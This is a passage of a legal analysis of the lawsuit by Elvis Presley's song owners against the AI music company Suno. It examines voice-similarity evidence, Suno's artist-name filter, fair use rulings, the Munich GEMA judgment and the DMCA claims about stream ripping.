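Speaker-recognition software measures resemblance more precisely. It turns each voice clip into a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and scores two clips by the cosine of the angle between their directions. The software is designed so that clips of the same person have nearly the same direction, so a score near 1 suggests the same speaker and a score near 0 suggests different speakers.

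A score for one exhibit would mean little without other scores to compare it with. As an invented example, suppose that different Presley recordings score 0.80 against each other, ordinary Suno rockabilly vocals score 0.40 against Presley, and good human impersonators score 0.60. An exhibit that scored 0.75 would then be hard to attribute to period style alone. The software would also need to be tested on singing, because developers usually train it on speech. It would need tests on old recordings too, because it might mistake the effects of 1950s microphones and echo for features of the voice. Presley's voice also changed between 1954 and 1977, so the choice of reference recordings would affect the scores.

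Melody matching tests whether the output contains the composition. An analyst writes out the vocal line as a series of intervals between notes, so that a change of key makes no difference, and looks for the best alignment with the original. "Can't Help Falling in Love" adapts part of its melody from "Plaisir d'amour", a French song from 1784, so a match in those bars could come from either song. The lyrics and the newer parts of the tune are better evidence.

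Suno's generation logs would be the best way to tell whether the model learned a voice in training or the user supplied it, because they should show whether the user attached any audio. An expert might also be able to use the logs to rerun the same prompt with and without Presley's name. The plaintiffs may be unable to rerun prompts for older tracks themselves, because Suno ended support for its earlier models when it launched v6. They would need a court order for access to the old weights, and Suno would need to have kept them.

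Training records would show whether Suno trained on Presley's recordings. In their own case, the labels have already used Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings by their audio fingerprints, to find their music in Suno's training data. In May they asked to add 61,026 recordings to their suit. Music Business Worldwide reports that the labels called this only a small fraction of the matches.

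The Presley plaintiffs could ask for the same comparison, but a fingerprint identifies only a particular recording. The fingerprint of Presley's "Can't Help Falling in Love" would not find UB40's version, though both contain the composition the plaintiffs own. To find other versions, the plaintiffs would need to fingerprint as many recordings of each song as possible or search the data by title. For their voice claims, fingerprints of Presley's own recordings would be enough to show that his voice was in the data, but not that the model can reproduce it.

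### Is Presley's name "a retrieval key"?

Fox Rothschild quotes the Presley plaintiffs as calling his name "a retrieval key for a set of performer-specific representations". The Isbell complaint used nearly the same words about Jason Isbell more than two months earlier, so the two lawsuits do not independently support the theory.

"Retrieval" makes more sense as a claim about association than as a claim that the software looks up a file on Presley. On this reading, the model learned to connect his name with his voice, so entering the name makes the voice more likely. In the design that the Isbell musicians describe, the prompt changes the probabilities of the codes, the weights determine how, and the finished product does not need access to any earlier recording.

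That could happen easily if Suno trained on descriptions that included performers' names. The musicians allege that it did, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it without direct knowledge. Suno denied it in a July 2026 statement, quoted by the musicians, which said that the company intentionally does not use artist names as a category of training metadata.

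Even if Suno's statement is true, its model could link a singer's name to a voice in other ways. Many songs that mention Elvis in their titles or lyrics are tributes whose singers imitate him. A model trained on them could link the word "Elvis" to an Elvis-like voice even if nobody had labelled any recording with his name. The musicians also suggest that Suno may use another AI product to write descriptions of its training audio, and that product could name or closely describe the performer.

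The link could also lie outside the music model. Suno returns a title, a written description, lyrics and a cover image along with the audio, and different components may produce them. When the musicians' side entered Michael Jackson's name, they got two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk" and a picture of a white glove. A language model that had never processed any audio could come up with both ideas, because many articles about Jackson mention his glove and moonwalk. The picture is good evidence that some part of the system connects the name with the man, but not that the music model has learned his voice.

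Many of the other examples have the same weakness. Suno described the result for Carly Simon as 1970s soft rock, and Mavis Staples's name led to three gospel songs called "Sunday Shoes". Both results fit the theory that the name unlocks a stored identity, but they fit equally well if the software turned the name into a genre before the music model received anything. For the blues singer Buddy Guy, the musicians go further and say the vocals evoke his timbre, register and phrasing, but they cite no measurement of the resemblance.

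An experiment could distinguish between the two theories. For each artist, a researcher would generate perhaps 100 tracks from the name and 100 from the style description that Suno displays for that name, then compare the voices with the artist's recordings. If the name adds nothing, the two sets should resemble the recordings about equally. If the tracks made from the name are clearly closer, the name is adding something specific to the performer.

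For Presley, the key evidence is "He Is Still The King". The lyrics given to the music model included his name, but two tracks from one prompt are too few to show which words produced the voice.

### The name filter

Suno used to refuse artists' names. The *Class Action Complaint* reproduces an old error message in which Suno told a user that the request contained the name of the band Foo Fighters and asked for a different one. In a newer message, Suno says that it doesn't reference artists directly and has replaced the prompt with similar styles. For Taylor Swift, these were "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop".

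The reported date of the change, January 2026, comes from mad.tv's account of Suno's 20 October court filing. This appears to be Suno's answer to the second lawsuit by Universal and Sony, which has the same date and parties. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026) summarises that answer in detail but doesn't mention artists' names, so the reported acknowledgement depends on mad.tv's account. The change of message in the Isbell complaint supports that account, though the old message comes from a video uploaded on 15 February, so either the video used older footage or the change didn't reach everyone at once.

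Besides the November press statement, three other statements by Suno are hard to square with this:

- In July 2026 the company said that its filters "block or prevent" the use of specific artist, song or album names as prompts.
- On 9 September, in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Brody said that Suno still blocks users from directly prompting for a song in the likeness of a known artist.
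- On 3 November, in the Isbell case, Suno told the court that it "has never allowed prompts for specific artists or copyrighted songs", according to Fox Rothschild.

Brody's version is the easiest to defend because it is about asking for an artist's likeness, not typing a name. The others can be true only if "prompt" means the text that reaches the music model, and most users would not read them that way. A user who types "Taylor Swift", sees a message about similar styles and gets a country-pop song has entered an artist's name and received a track.

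Converting an artist's name into an accurate style description could still protect some artists quite well. Thousands of singers fit "Country Pop", so that description is unlikely to produce Swift's voice. Presley is harder to protect this way because a description like "1950s rockabilly, rich baritone, slapback echo" fits far fewer singers, and he is the best known of them. The more distinctive an artist's style is, the less conversion helps.

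The musicians also allege that conversion doesn't always remove the name. They say that when someone entered Common's real name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, version 5.5 produced a song with that name in its title and chorus. Version 6 allegedly still does this. If the account is accurate, the name was still present when some component wrote the lyrics, and it reached the music model as part of them. MusicRadar reports that several of the Willie Colón songs had his name in both their titles and their lyrics.

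Isbell's lawyers also allege that people who earn commission for bringing Suno new subscribers have published tutorials on defeating the filter. They argue that this shows Suno wants the filter to look stronger than it is. A filter that was rushed or poorly tested would probably be weak too, so proving Suno's motive requires other evidence, such as internal messages.

Suno denies that listeners could confuse its outputs with a real artist's voice. This denial is separate from its statements about names and concerns only how close the resemblance is. The model could still have learned from famous singers, and some outputs could still sound like them.

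A convincing imitation of Presley would not prove that Suno's name filter failed, because a prompt that contains no name can produce a Presley-like track without triggering the filter. IBTimes UK notes that the amended complaint does not establish a failure of Suno's safeguards. The safeguards in the company's November statement, which VICE quotes, all apply to user input (names, uploaded audio and lyrics). To catch an imitation that comes from the model itself, Suno would have to check the finished track, for example by comparing its vocals with a list of protected voices. Such a check would sometimes block users who upload their own voice and happen to sound like Elvis.

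## Did Suno infringe the copyright in the songs?

The plaintiffs claim that Suno infringed copyright by copying the 859 compositions to train its models, and again by generating outputs that repeat the compositions' melodies or lyrics. Either claim could succeed without the other, because a model can train on a song without ever reproducing it, or reproduce a song that it learned from a licensed cover.

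A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute, perform, display and adapt a work, as Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains. For each song, the plaintiffs must prove that they own the copyright and that Suno did one of those things without permission. Suno can then defend the copying, mainly as fair use.

Proving ownership could take some work. A song published in the US before 1964 lost its copyright after 28 years unless somebody renewed it, and shares in old songs change hands through inheritance and catalogue sales. In the labels' second suit, Suno said it lacked knowledge of who owned the 60,202 recordings and challenged the copyright registrations, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The same tactic here might remove some songs from the list but is unlikely to defeat the whole claim.

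### Copies made for training

In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Universal and Sony allege that Suno copied the recordings several times during training. They say Suno downloaded the recordings, converted them to standard formats, made further copies in a code that its models could use, and fed those copies to the models.

A downloaded file normally contains the whole song, so there is no need to argue whether the copy is similar enough to the original. Suno also cannot blame its users, because they had no part in collecting the recordings. The disputes are over whether a particular song was in the data and whether fair use excuses the copying.

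On the first point, the plaintiffs rely on Suno's admission to the record labels that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Fox Rothschild reports that the plaintiffs call it "a near certainty" that those files included their works.

The inference that a song was in the data is very strong for famous songs, because any recording of the composition would be enough. If, hypothetically, Suno collected 95% of the music files online and its misses were random, a song with five recordings online would be missing from the data about once in 3.2 million cases. A song with only one recording would be missing once in 20, so if 100 of the 859 works had only one recording, about five would be missing. But the misses may not have been random. A filter for "reasonable quality" might have rejected every scratchy transfer of a minor 1950s single.

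Suno has not strongly disputed this point elsewhere. Before the German lawsuit, it admitted training on the six songs in dispute and on other works in GEMA's repertoire, according to a GEMA statement in Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*.

Suno might do better by arguing that the plaintiffs sued too late, a defence it has already raised against the labels. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and Suno launched its first beta version in July 2023, more than three years before the Presley plaintiffs filed. But federal courts in California generally count the three years from when the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the copying, and the labels say that Suno refused to disclose its training data, calling it "confidential business information". Any copies Suno made for its later models would also fall within the three years.

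### Outputs that repeat a song

For the outputs, the plaintiffs must also prove substantial similarity, meaning that an AI track takes enough of what copyright protects in the song. In California's federal courts, experts first compare elements such as melody, leaving out any that copyright doesn't protect. A jury then decides whether the two works seem substantially alike as a whole.

The labels' evidence shows how such a comparison might be done. They collected 29 outputs resembling "Johnny B. Goode", 10 resembling "Rock Around the Clock" and 10 resembling "Great Balls of Fire". For some of these, they transcribed the output and the original in the same key, then marked notes red if they matched in both pitch and rhythm and orange if they matched in only one. The labels supplied the lyrics, so only the musical matches count. The three songs come from the same period as Presley's early hits,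 which makes it more believable that Suno's older models could reproduce his songs too.

The labels do not currently claim that any of these outputs infringe their copyrights. They cite the outputs only as evidence of training, unless the outputs turn out to contain parts of the actual recordings. That is sensible, because copyright in a recording does not cover soundalikes. A new performance of a song still uses the composition, however, so the Presley plaintiffs, as owners of compositions, can bring a claim over outputs that the labels can't easily bring.

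The harder question is who makes the copy. Fox Rothschild describes the claim as direct infringement, so Suno itself must have done the copying. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires the defendant's own conduct to be the direct cause of the copy. Suno could compare itself to a shop with a photocopier, where the customer chooses what to copy and presses the button.

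The photocopier comparison fails for most text prompts. A photocopier's user supplies the book, but a Suno user who types a style description supplies none of the song, and one who pastes in the lyrics supplies the words without the tune. The Munich court reasoned similarly. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the court held Suno responsible because GEMA's prompts were simple and did not determine the music. Suno's argument is much stronger when a user uploads a Presley recording and asks for a new version. If many of the exhibits came from uploads, the plaintiffs might need to argue that Suno is liable for its users' infringement, a separate claim with different requirements.

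#### Must the plaintiffs have an output for every song?

On the estimate given earlier, at most 92 of the 859 works appear in the recordings. Suno could argue that the output claim should end for the rest, but that argument would probably fail at the start of a case. Suno tried a similar one in *Justice v. Suno*, the case brought by independent musicians. *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims* (Moreno, 2026) reported on 21 August that a Massachusetts federal judge had rejected it.

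Those musicians had not identified any output that resembled their own songs. The judge said there was "no categorical requirement" to produce one at that stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc.* They only had to make it plausible that such outputs existed, and they did so by alleging that Suno designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on, supplying about 100 outputs that imitated other people's songs or artists, and quoting the chief executive's comments about what the model could do.

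The Presley plaintiffs have a stronger version of the same case, because dozens of their examples allegedly copy songs they own. But the ruling concerns only what a complaint must contain. To win damages over outputs at trial, they would have to show an infringing output of each song. For the 767 or more songs without one, they would have to rely on the training claim.

### What US courts have decided about training

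Fair use permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The defendant has to prove fair use. In its October answer to the labels, Suno argued that any copying was fair use because it took place in a back-end process that the public never sees and was done to make a new product.

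No court has ruled on fair use in the labels' cases against Suno or its competitor Udio. In the first Suno case, in Massachusetts, the deadline for motions that could decide the issue is 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants the second suit to wait for that decision. It may ask for a similar delay in the Presley case in California, but the plaintiffs there aren't parties to the Massachusetts case and could object to waiting for a result that doesn't bind them.

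Two judges in the Northern District of California, where the Presley case is pending, ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

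Neither case has produced an appeal ruling on fair use. *Bartz* ended with a settlement, which the court approved on 20 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The *Kadrey* plaintiffs want to appeal, but the judge decided in July that they must wait until the issue can be appealed alongside other cases, according to Weld's *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* (2026).

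The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, was the first appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. On 29 September 2026 it ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material made from Westlaw's headnotes, editors' short summaries of points of law. But ROSS's tool only returned existing passages from court opinions. The judges distinguished it from generative AI and left open whether training generative AI is fair use, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

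None of these decisions binds the judge in the Presley case. A federal trial judge in California must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, and neither has decided whether training generative AI is fair use. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* come from the same court, and *Justice* comes from Massachusetts, but trial judges do not have to follow each other. The Third Circuit's ruling carries more weight because it comes from an appeals court, but it binds only courts in its own region.

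In the pending case most like this one, Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic in the same California court over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on fair use in October. On 21 October she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Atkins (2026) in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test both sides at hearings, so these comments don't reveal much about how she will rule, but they do suggest that the outputs will matter to her decision.

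### Why Suno copied the songs

The first factor concerns whether the copying served a new purpose, which courts call transformative use. Suno's best argument is that it used the songs to teach a program how music works, and that the program then makes new songs. This resembles what Alsup called "quintessentially transformative" in *Bartz*. After losing in Munich, Suno said it had trained its models from the beginning to create new songs and not to reproduce existing ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*.

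The plaintiffs can answer that Suno took their songs to sell music of its own. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), which binds the California court, the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is unlikely to be fair use without some other justification. The labels use that decision to argue that the only purpose of Suno's models is to produce competing music files.

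This is a bigger problem for Suno than for chatbot makers. Anthropic defends training on lyrics partly by saying it helps Claude understand language and supports work in science, business and education, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. Suno's product makes music, so the company can't point to a similar range of uses outside music.

Both sides can use the ROSS decision. Suno, like ROSS, copied material to build a product for the same market, but Suno's product generates new expression, which ROSS's did not. The Third Circuit also rejected ROSS's argument that its copying was only an intermediate step. It said such copying must be necessary and that "ease is not a justification for copying", according to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves,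 which were free.

The plaintiffs can cite v6 to argue that if Suno can build its best model with licensed music, it never needed to take theirs. Suno could reply that it also relied on what it had learned from earlier models, so v6 does not prove that a company could have started with licensed music alone. That argument would be awkward for Suno because it implies that v6 still benefits from the copying in dispute.

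This factor probably favours the plaintiffs, though less clearly than they suggest. A judge will side with Suno if they see its purpose as learning musical patterns, but not if they see it as supplying people with music to listen to. *Bartz* makes the first view credible, but Alsup was not considering a system that allegedly gives users complete copies of the works.

### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

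The second factor favours the plaintiffs because copyright protects creative works, such as songs, more strongly than factual ones. Suno can argue that the songs were already published and that its models learn from things nobody owns, such as common chord progressions. These are fair points, but this factor rarely decides a case. ROSS won on it because headnotes are fairly factual, but still lost the case.

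The third factor is how much Suno copied, presumably the whole of each song. Suno's best answer is that a model can't learn how a song develops from verse to chorus by training on ten-second clips, and that the amount the public receives matters more than the amount a computer processes. For example, a search engine may copy whole books to show users short extracts.

That answer works much better for a song that never appears in an output. In *Kadrey*, Meta's model could not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of the authors' books, even when an expert tried to extract them. Exhibit A-5 allegedly contains all of "Can't Help Falling in Love". If the plaintiffs can show that the song came from the model and not from an upload, Suno can't say that the copying was only internal.

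### How Suno affects the market for the songs

The fourth factor is likely to get the most attention, because the plaintiffs can claim three different kinds of loss.

The simplest form of harm is substitution, where somebody uses a Suno output instead of paying for the original song. A human singer who releases a cover of "Can't Help Falling in Love" owes its publisher a royalty. If a Suno user can get a complete version without anyone paying that royalty, the publisher loses the kind of income that copyright is supposed to secure. Suno can reply that such outputs are rare and violate its rules, and that most people who want to hear the song will stream Presley's recording.

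The second possible loss is market dilution, in which large numbers of new AI songs reduce the income from human-made songs without copying them. A group of music trade bodies supports this theory in the Anthropic lyrics case, where their lawyers, Pryor Cashman (2026), argue that harm counts even when the outputs are not substantially similar to the works the developer copied. The scale could be large. Suno said in February that it had more than 2 million paying subscribers, and the labels say some of its outputs have had more than 5 million streams.

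Judge Chhabria thought dilution could defeat fair use if authors had proper evidence of it. Judge Alsup rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competition for authors. Judge Lee also questioned whether Claude's lyrics threaten the market for existing ones. The publishers said that users had asked Claude for "synthetic" lyrics nearly 120,000 times in six months. Anthropic replied that the publishers could not identify any specific harm. The number of requests doesn't show whether anyone stopped listening to or licensing an existing song.

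The dilution argument is also weaker for the Presley plaintiffs than for most musicians. Someone who wants "Can't Help Falling in Love" for a wedding won't accept an anonymous AI ballad, so very famous songs should be among the last to lose their market. The complaint's warning that the next Elvis won't pick up a guitar is about future musicians, whereas the fourth factor concerns the market for the works that Suno copied. The plaintiffs would need evidence about their own catalogue, such as examples of film producers who used to license 1950s songs and now generate something similar.

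#### The licensing deals

The third kind of loss is the fee that Suno would have paid for permission to train. The plaintiffs argue that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that a working market for such licences exists. Suno relied on those licences to launch v6 in September 2026, and it shares revenue from the model with artists and their labels, according to ERR's Estonian report *Tehismuusikarobot Suno sai plaadifirmad enda seljataha*. The plaintiffs say that if Suno pays other owners for training material, its unpaid use of their songs deprives them of the same income. They also see the deals as part of a strategy to infringe first and settle cheaply later.

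Udio's deals may be even more useful, because they extend further into songwriting. The publisher Kobalt reached one in April 2026, and in June the National Music Publishers' Association announced an industry-wide deal that it said would value songs and recordings equally. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026) quotes the association's president as saying Udio accepted that it needed publishers' permission. The Presley plaintiffs own compositions, so the price of using songs is closer to their claimed loss than the price of using recordings.

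Suno can reply, with good reason, that the argument is circular. A company owes a fee for training only if training requires permission, and that is what the court has to decide. If fair use covers the training, the owner hasn't lost a fee, any more than a book's author loses one when a critic quotes a sentence. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected claims for lost training fees. In the lyrics case, Judge Lee wrote in March 2025 that the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use was still unsettled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*.

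The Third Circuit took the opposite view in September, when it counted harm to a developing market for training licences against ROSS. According to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), copyright owners will probably cite that point in other AI cases. They will, because that part of the decision is the easiest to apply to generative AI. But a judge could accept that the market exists and still hold that a more transformative use than ROSS's doesn't require a paid licence.

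Suno can also argue that the price of its Warner deal doesn't simply reflect the value of training data, because the deal also ended a lawsuit and included Suno's acquisition of Warner's concert service, Songkick. Evidence rules also limit the use of settlements to prove that a disputed claim was valid, although the plaintiffs would say they are using this one to prove that a market exists. Suno's deals with BMG and Believe are better examples for the plaintiffs if those companies had no lawsuit to settle.

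Finally, Suno could argue that its copying has not damaged the market. Judge Lee noted that the market for training licences grew during the Anthropic case. But the fourth factor also covers what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. If every AI company could lawfully train on songs for free, few would pay for permission, and the licensing market would shrink to things like extra files, new recordings and the use of artists' names.

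The argument about lost licence fees probably matters more to the case as a whole than any of the recordings do, because it applies to all 859 works, including those nobody has asked Suno to imitate. A reproduced song is strong evidence of substitution for that song, but the plaintiffs have no known outputs for most of the works on their list.

### The Munich judgment

The Munich Regional Court is the only court to have decided whether Suno's own training was fair use. On 31 July 2026, it ruled on six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued over the music, not the lyrics. Because the training took place in the US, the judges applied American law to it and held that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno.

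GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, a style and the title, without describing the melody or harmony. They repeated the prompt until they got a close match. "Atemlos" took 176 attempts and "Big in Japan" 124, while the other songs took between 4 and 14. The judges listened to the tracks and compared the music themselves, and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the songs, and that Suno had infringed copyright both by storing them in the model and by producing the outputs.

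That finding suggests that the trained model itself could be a third kind of copy in the Presley case. The US legal definition of a copy includes an object from which a machine can reproduce the work. If the model qualifies, the plaintiffs' request to destroy material in its weights is stronger. But courts disagree about whether models contain the works they trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images.

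On fair use, the Munich judges distinguished their case from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because those cases involved no substantially similar outputs, whereas GEMA had produced some. They also counted how Suno obtained the music against it under the first factor, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, and found that the outputs could replace the originals in the market.

One step in the court's reasoning about the market is weak. The court noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024 and concluded that the effect on the market was obvious, even if only one prompt in 4 or one in 176 produced a close copy. But GEMA got those rates by entering the lyrics of the song it wanted, so they don't apply to all of Suno's visitors, very few of whom can have entered the lyrics of "Atemlos". The court had better evidence in YouTube tutorials that showed people how to make cover versions of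 well-known songs with Suno.

The ruling has no authority in California, but the distinction based on outputs is likely to be influential because it comes partly from *Bartz*. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if the outputs users received had been infringing. The Presley plaintiffs say Suno's outputs are infringing.

The distinction may help the plaintiffs with only some of their songs, though. Suno could argue that A-5 affects fair use for "Can't Help Falling in Love" but not for a song that its models have never reproduced. The plaintiffs would answer that Suno copied all the songs together, for one purpose, into one system that can reproduce them. The Munich court didn't have to choose between these positions, since GEMA had a matching output for each of its six works. It added that not all models memorise their training data, and that it rejected fair use only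 in this specific case.

The judgment is not final. Suno says the court misunderstood its technology and US law. A later analysis on Mondaq reports that the company has announced that it intends to appeal, but does not say whether it has filed an appeal.

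## Did Suno break the law in how it obtained the music?

The plaintiffs bring the circumvention claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to deal with digital copying, and the claim about removed credits under section 1202. The two claims make up about $23.6 million of the total the plaintiffs seek.

Suno could win on fair use and still lose the section 1201 claim. Fair use excuses copying, but section 1201 prohibits getting past a technical barrier, whatever the person does next. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that a copyright owner doesn't have to show that the circumvention led to any infringement. The court left open whether fair use could ever be a defence to circumvention, so Suno can still raise it.

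Proof of illegal downloading could also help the labels by weakening Suno's fair use defence, because Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic's pirated books, as Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026) explains.

### Stream ripping and the rolling cipher

Every YouTube video has two web addresses. One leads to the page with the video player, and the other, which viewers don't see, leads to the media file. The record labels allege that YouTube scrambles the hidden address with a rolling cipher, a method that it changes from time to time. Stream ripping means using other software to reach the file and save it.

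Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DLP, according to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), the Massachusetts judge's ruling in their first suit. So their dispute is mostly about whether the downloading was illegal. The Presley plaintiffs also allege illegal downloading.

They also allege that Suno used an outside vendor to get past logins, paywalls, bot defences and CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The same lawyers had already named a vendor in another suit against Suno in the same court. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed on 31 August for a Latin music company, identifies the vendor as Bright Data, an Israeli firm, and sues it alongside Suno. Bright Data sells proxy services, which relay a customer's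 requests through many other internet addresses, so that one machine downloading thousands of files looks like thousands of separate visitors.

Bright Data calls its tools ethical and advertises "One API call. Any website. Zero blocks." It has defeated claims by X and Meta that its scraping breached their terms of service, but those cases don't help Suno much, because a company can comply with a contract and still bypass an access control.

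### Access or copying?

The section 1201 claim depends on a distinction that Congress drew between two kinds of technical measure:

| | Measure that controls access | Measure that controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A paywall | Software that stops a subscriber from saving a film |
| Getting past it | Illegal | Not covered by section 1201 |
| Selling tools designed to get past it | Illegal | Illegal |

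The gap in the table exists because someone who gets past a copy control may be making a lawful copy, and if the copy is unlawful, the owner can sue for ordinary infringement. Nvidia, which faces a similar YouTube claim, argued in February that the gap lets the public make fair use of works, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*.

Suno says the rolling cipher controls only copying, because anyone can already watch YouTube for free. In October 2025, it accused the labels of conflating "accessing" songs with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels’ Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025).

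Judge Saylor was not persuaded, at least at this stage, and on 18 August 2026 he let the labels add the claim. He relied heavily on *Disney v. VidAngel*, a Ninth Circuit case about encrypted DVDs. The studios had given the decryption keys only to makers of licensed players. VidAngel could have watched its discs on such a player, but it decrypted them with other software, and the court held that this was circumvention. Saylor wrote that if free viewing were decisive, DVD encryption would stop being an access control as soon as the studios gave away a player with every disc.

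The result changes if there is another easy way to reach the work. In *Lexmark*, a case about printer cartridges, anyone who bought the printer could read the protected program straight from its memory. The Sixth Circuit compared the company's security measure to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. Saylor saw no sign of a similar gap at YouTube, since the labels allege that the player is the only authorised way to reach the music.

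But he left two factual questions open: what the player has to do to reach the file, and how the downloading tools work. The second may be Suno's best chance. Courts have held that using somebody else's password isn't circumvention, because the user goes through the barrier in the normal way, just without permission. If YT-DLP uses a key that YouTube issues to ordinary visitors, Suno can argue that it did much the same. The plaintiffs would cite *VidAngel*, where only licensed players got the keys, though the comparison is imperfect because a web browser is less exclusive than a licensed DVD player.

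Two days later Saylor let the same claim proceed in *Justice v. Suno*, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Because the same judge considered the same argument in both Massachusetts cases, the two rulings are not independent opinions.

### What California judges have held

Californian judges have mostly agreed with him. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a judge in the Northern District let a claim over the rolling cipher go forward even though the public could watch the videos. Three more rulings came in cases that the YouTube company Ted Entertainment and others brought over AI training:

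- In August, Judge André Birotte in Los Angeles ruled against Snap, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported.
- On 2 October, a judge refused to dismiss the case against ByteDance. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that it circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, according to Atkins (2026), in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
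- A week later, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled against Apple. He reasoned that YouTube's measures restrict access to the site and its intended streaming technology, so reaching the videos another way can be circumvention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*.

All of these rulings came before the court had heard evidence about how the cipher works. They suggest that the Presley plaintiffs' claim will survive a motion to dismiss, but not that it will win at trial.

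The lawyer Kieran McCarthy criticizes this trend in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”* (2026). Writing about *Cordova*, he complains that the DMCA is consuming copyright law where public content is concerned. His objection is serious because nearly any measure that stops people from saving a file also stops them from reaching it by an unapproved route. If that is enough to make the measure an access control, little remains of the category that Congress left out of the ban. Suno and Udio made a similar argument when they supported the appeal of Yout, a stream-ripping service.

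The allegations about the vendor raise different problems because they involve different barriers. A login or paywall is plainly an access control, though Suno could say it had an account. It is less clear whether bot defences are access controls. On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, which had bypassed the anti-bot system protecting Google's search results, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. She let Google try again on some claims. In Reddit's suit against SerpApi, another court held that Google's system could count as an access control even though human users can see the same content, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

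In a case against OpenAI, a New York judge held that robots.txt, a file that only asks crawlers to stay away from parts of a website, doesn't control access because crawlers can ignore it (quoted in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) on Barry Sookman's blog).

### Can owners of compositions use this claim?

The labels are suing over recordings, and the musicians in *Justice* own both the compositions and the recordings. Neither ruling addressed a claim by someone who owns only the composition.

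In principle the composition's owner should be able to sue, because the statute protects any copyrighted work behind an access control. That includes the composition in a recorded performance, even though YouTube built the barrier mainly to protect video and audio files.

However, the statute also says that the measure must work "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google failed to plausibly allege that its system operated with the authority of the people whose content appeared in the search results, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. The Presley plaintiffs are in a better position because they are the copyright owners, but they may still have to show that they authorised YouTube to guard their songs. A licence that lets YouTube stream the compositions through its player would probably be enough. Authority is harder to show for an unlicensed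 fan upload, unless the publisher later approved it, for example by taking a share of the advertising money.

Suno could also argue that YouTube's cipher doesn't control access to a famous composition, since the composition is widely available on CDs, in songbooks and on other websites. This argument is probably too broad, because the court in *VidAngel* treated the encryption on discs as an access control even though the films were also available in other ways.

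The Munich judgment, which also concerned compositions, gives composition owners some support. The court held that ripping the songs from YouTube was not "lawful access", according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Suno therefore couldn't use a European exception for data mining. But that exception has its own rules, and the ruling doesn't decide who can sue under section 1201.

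### Did Suno get these 859 works from behind a barrier?

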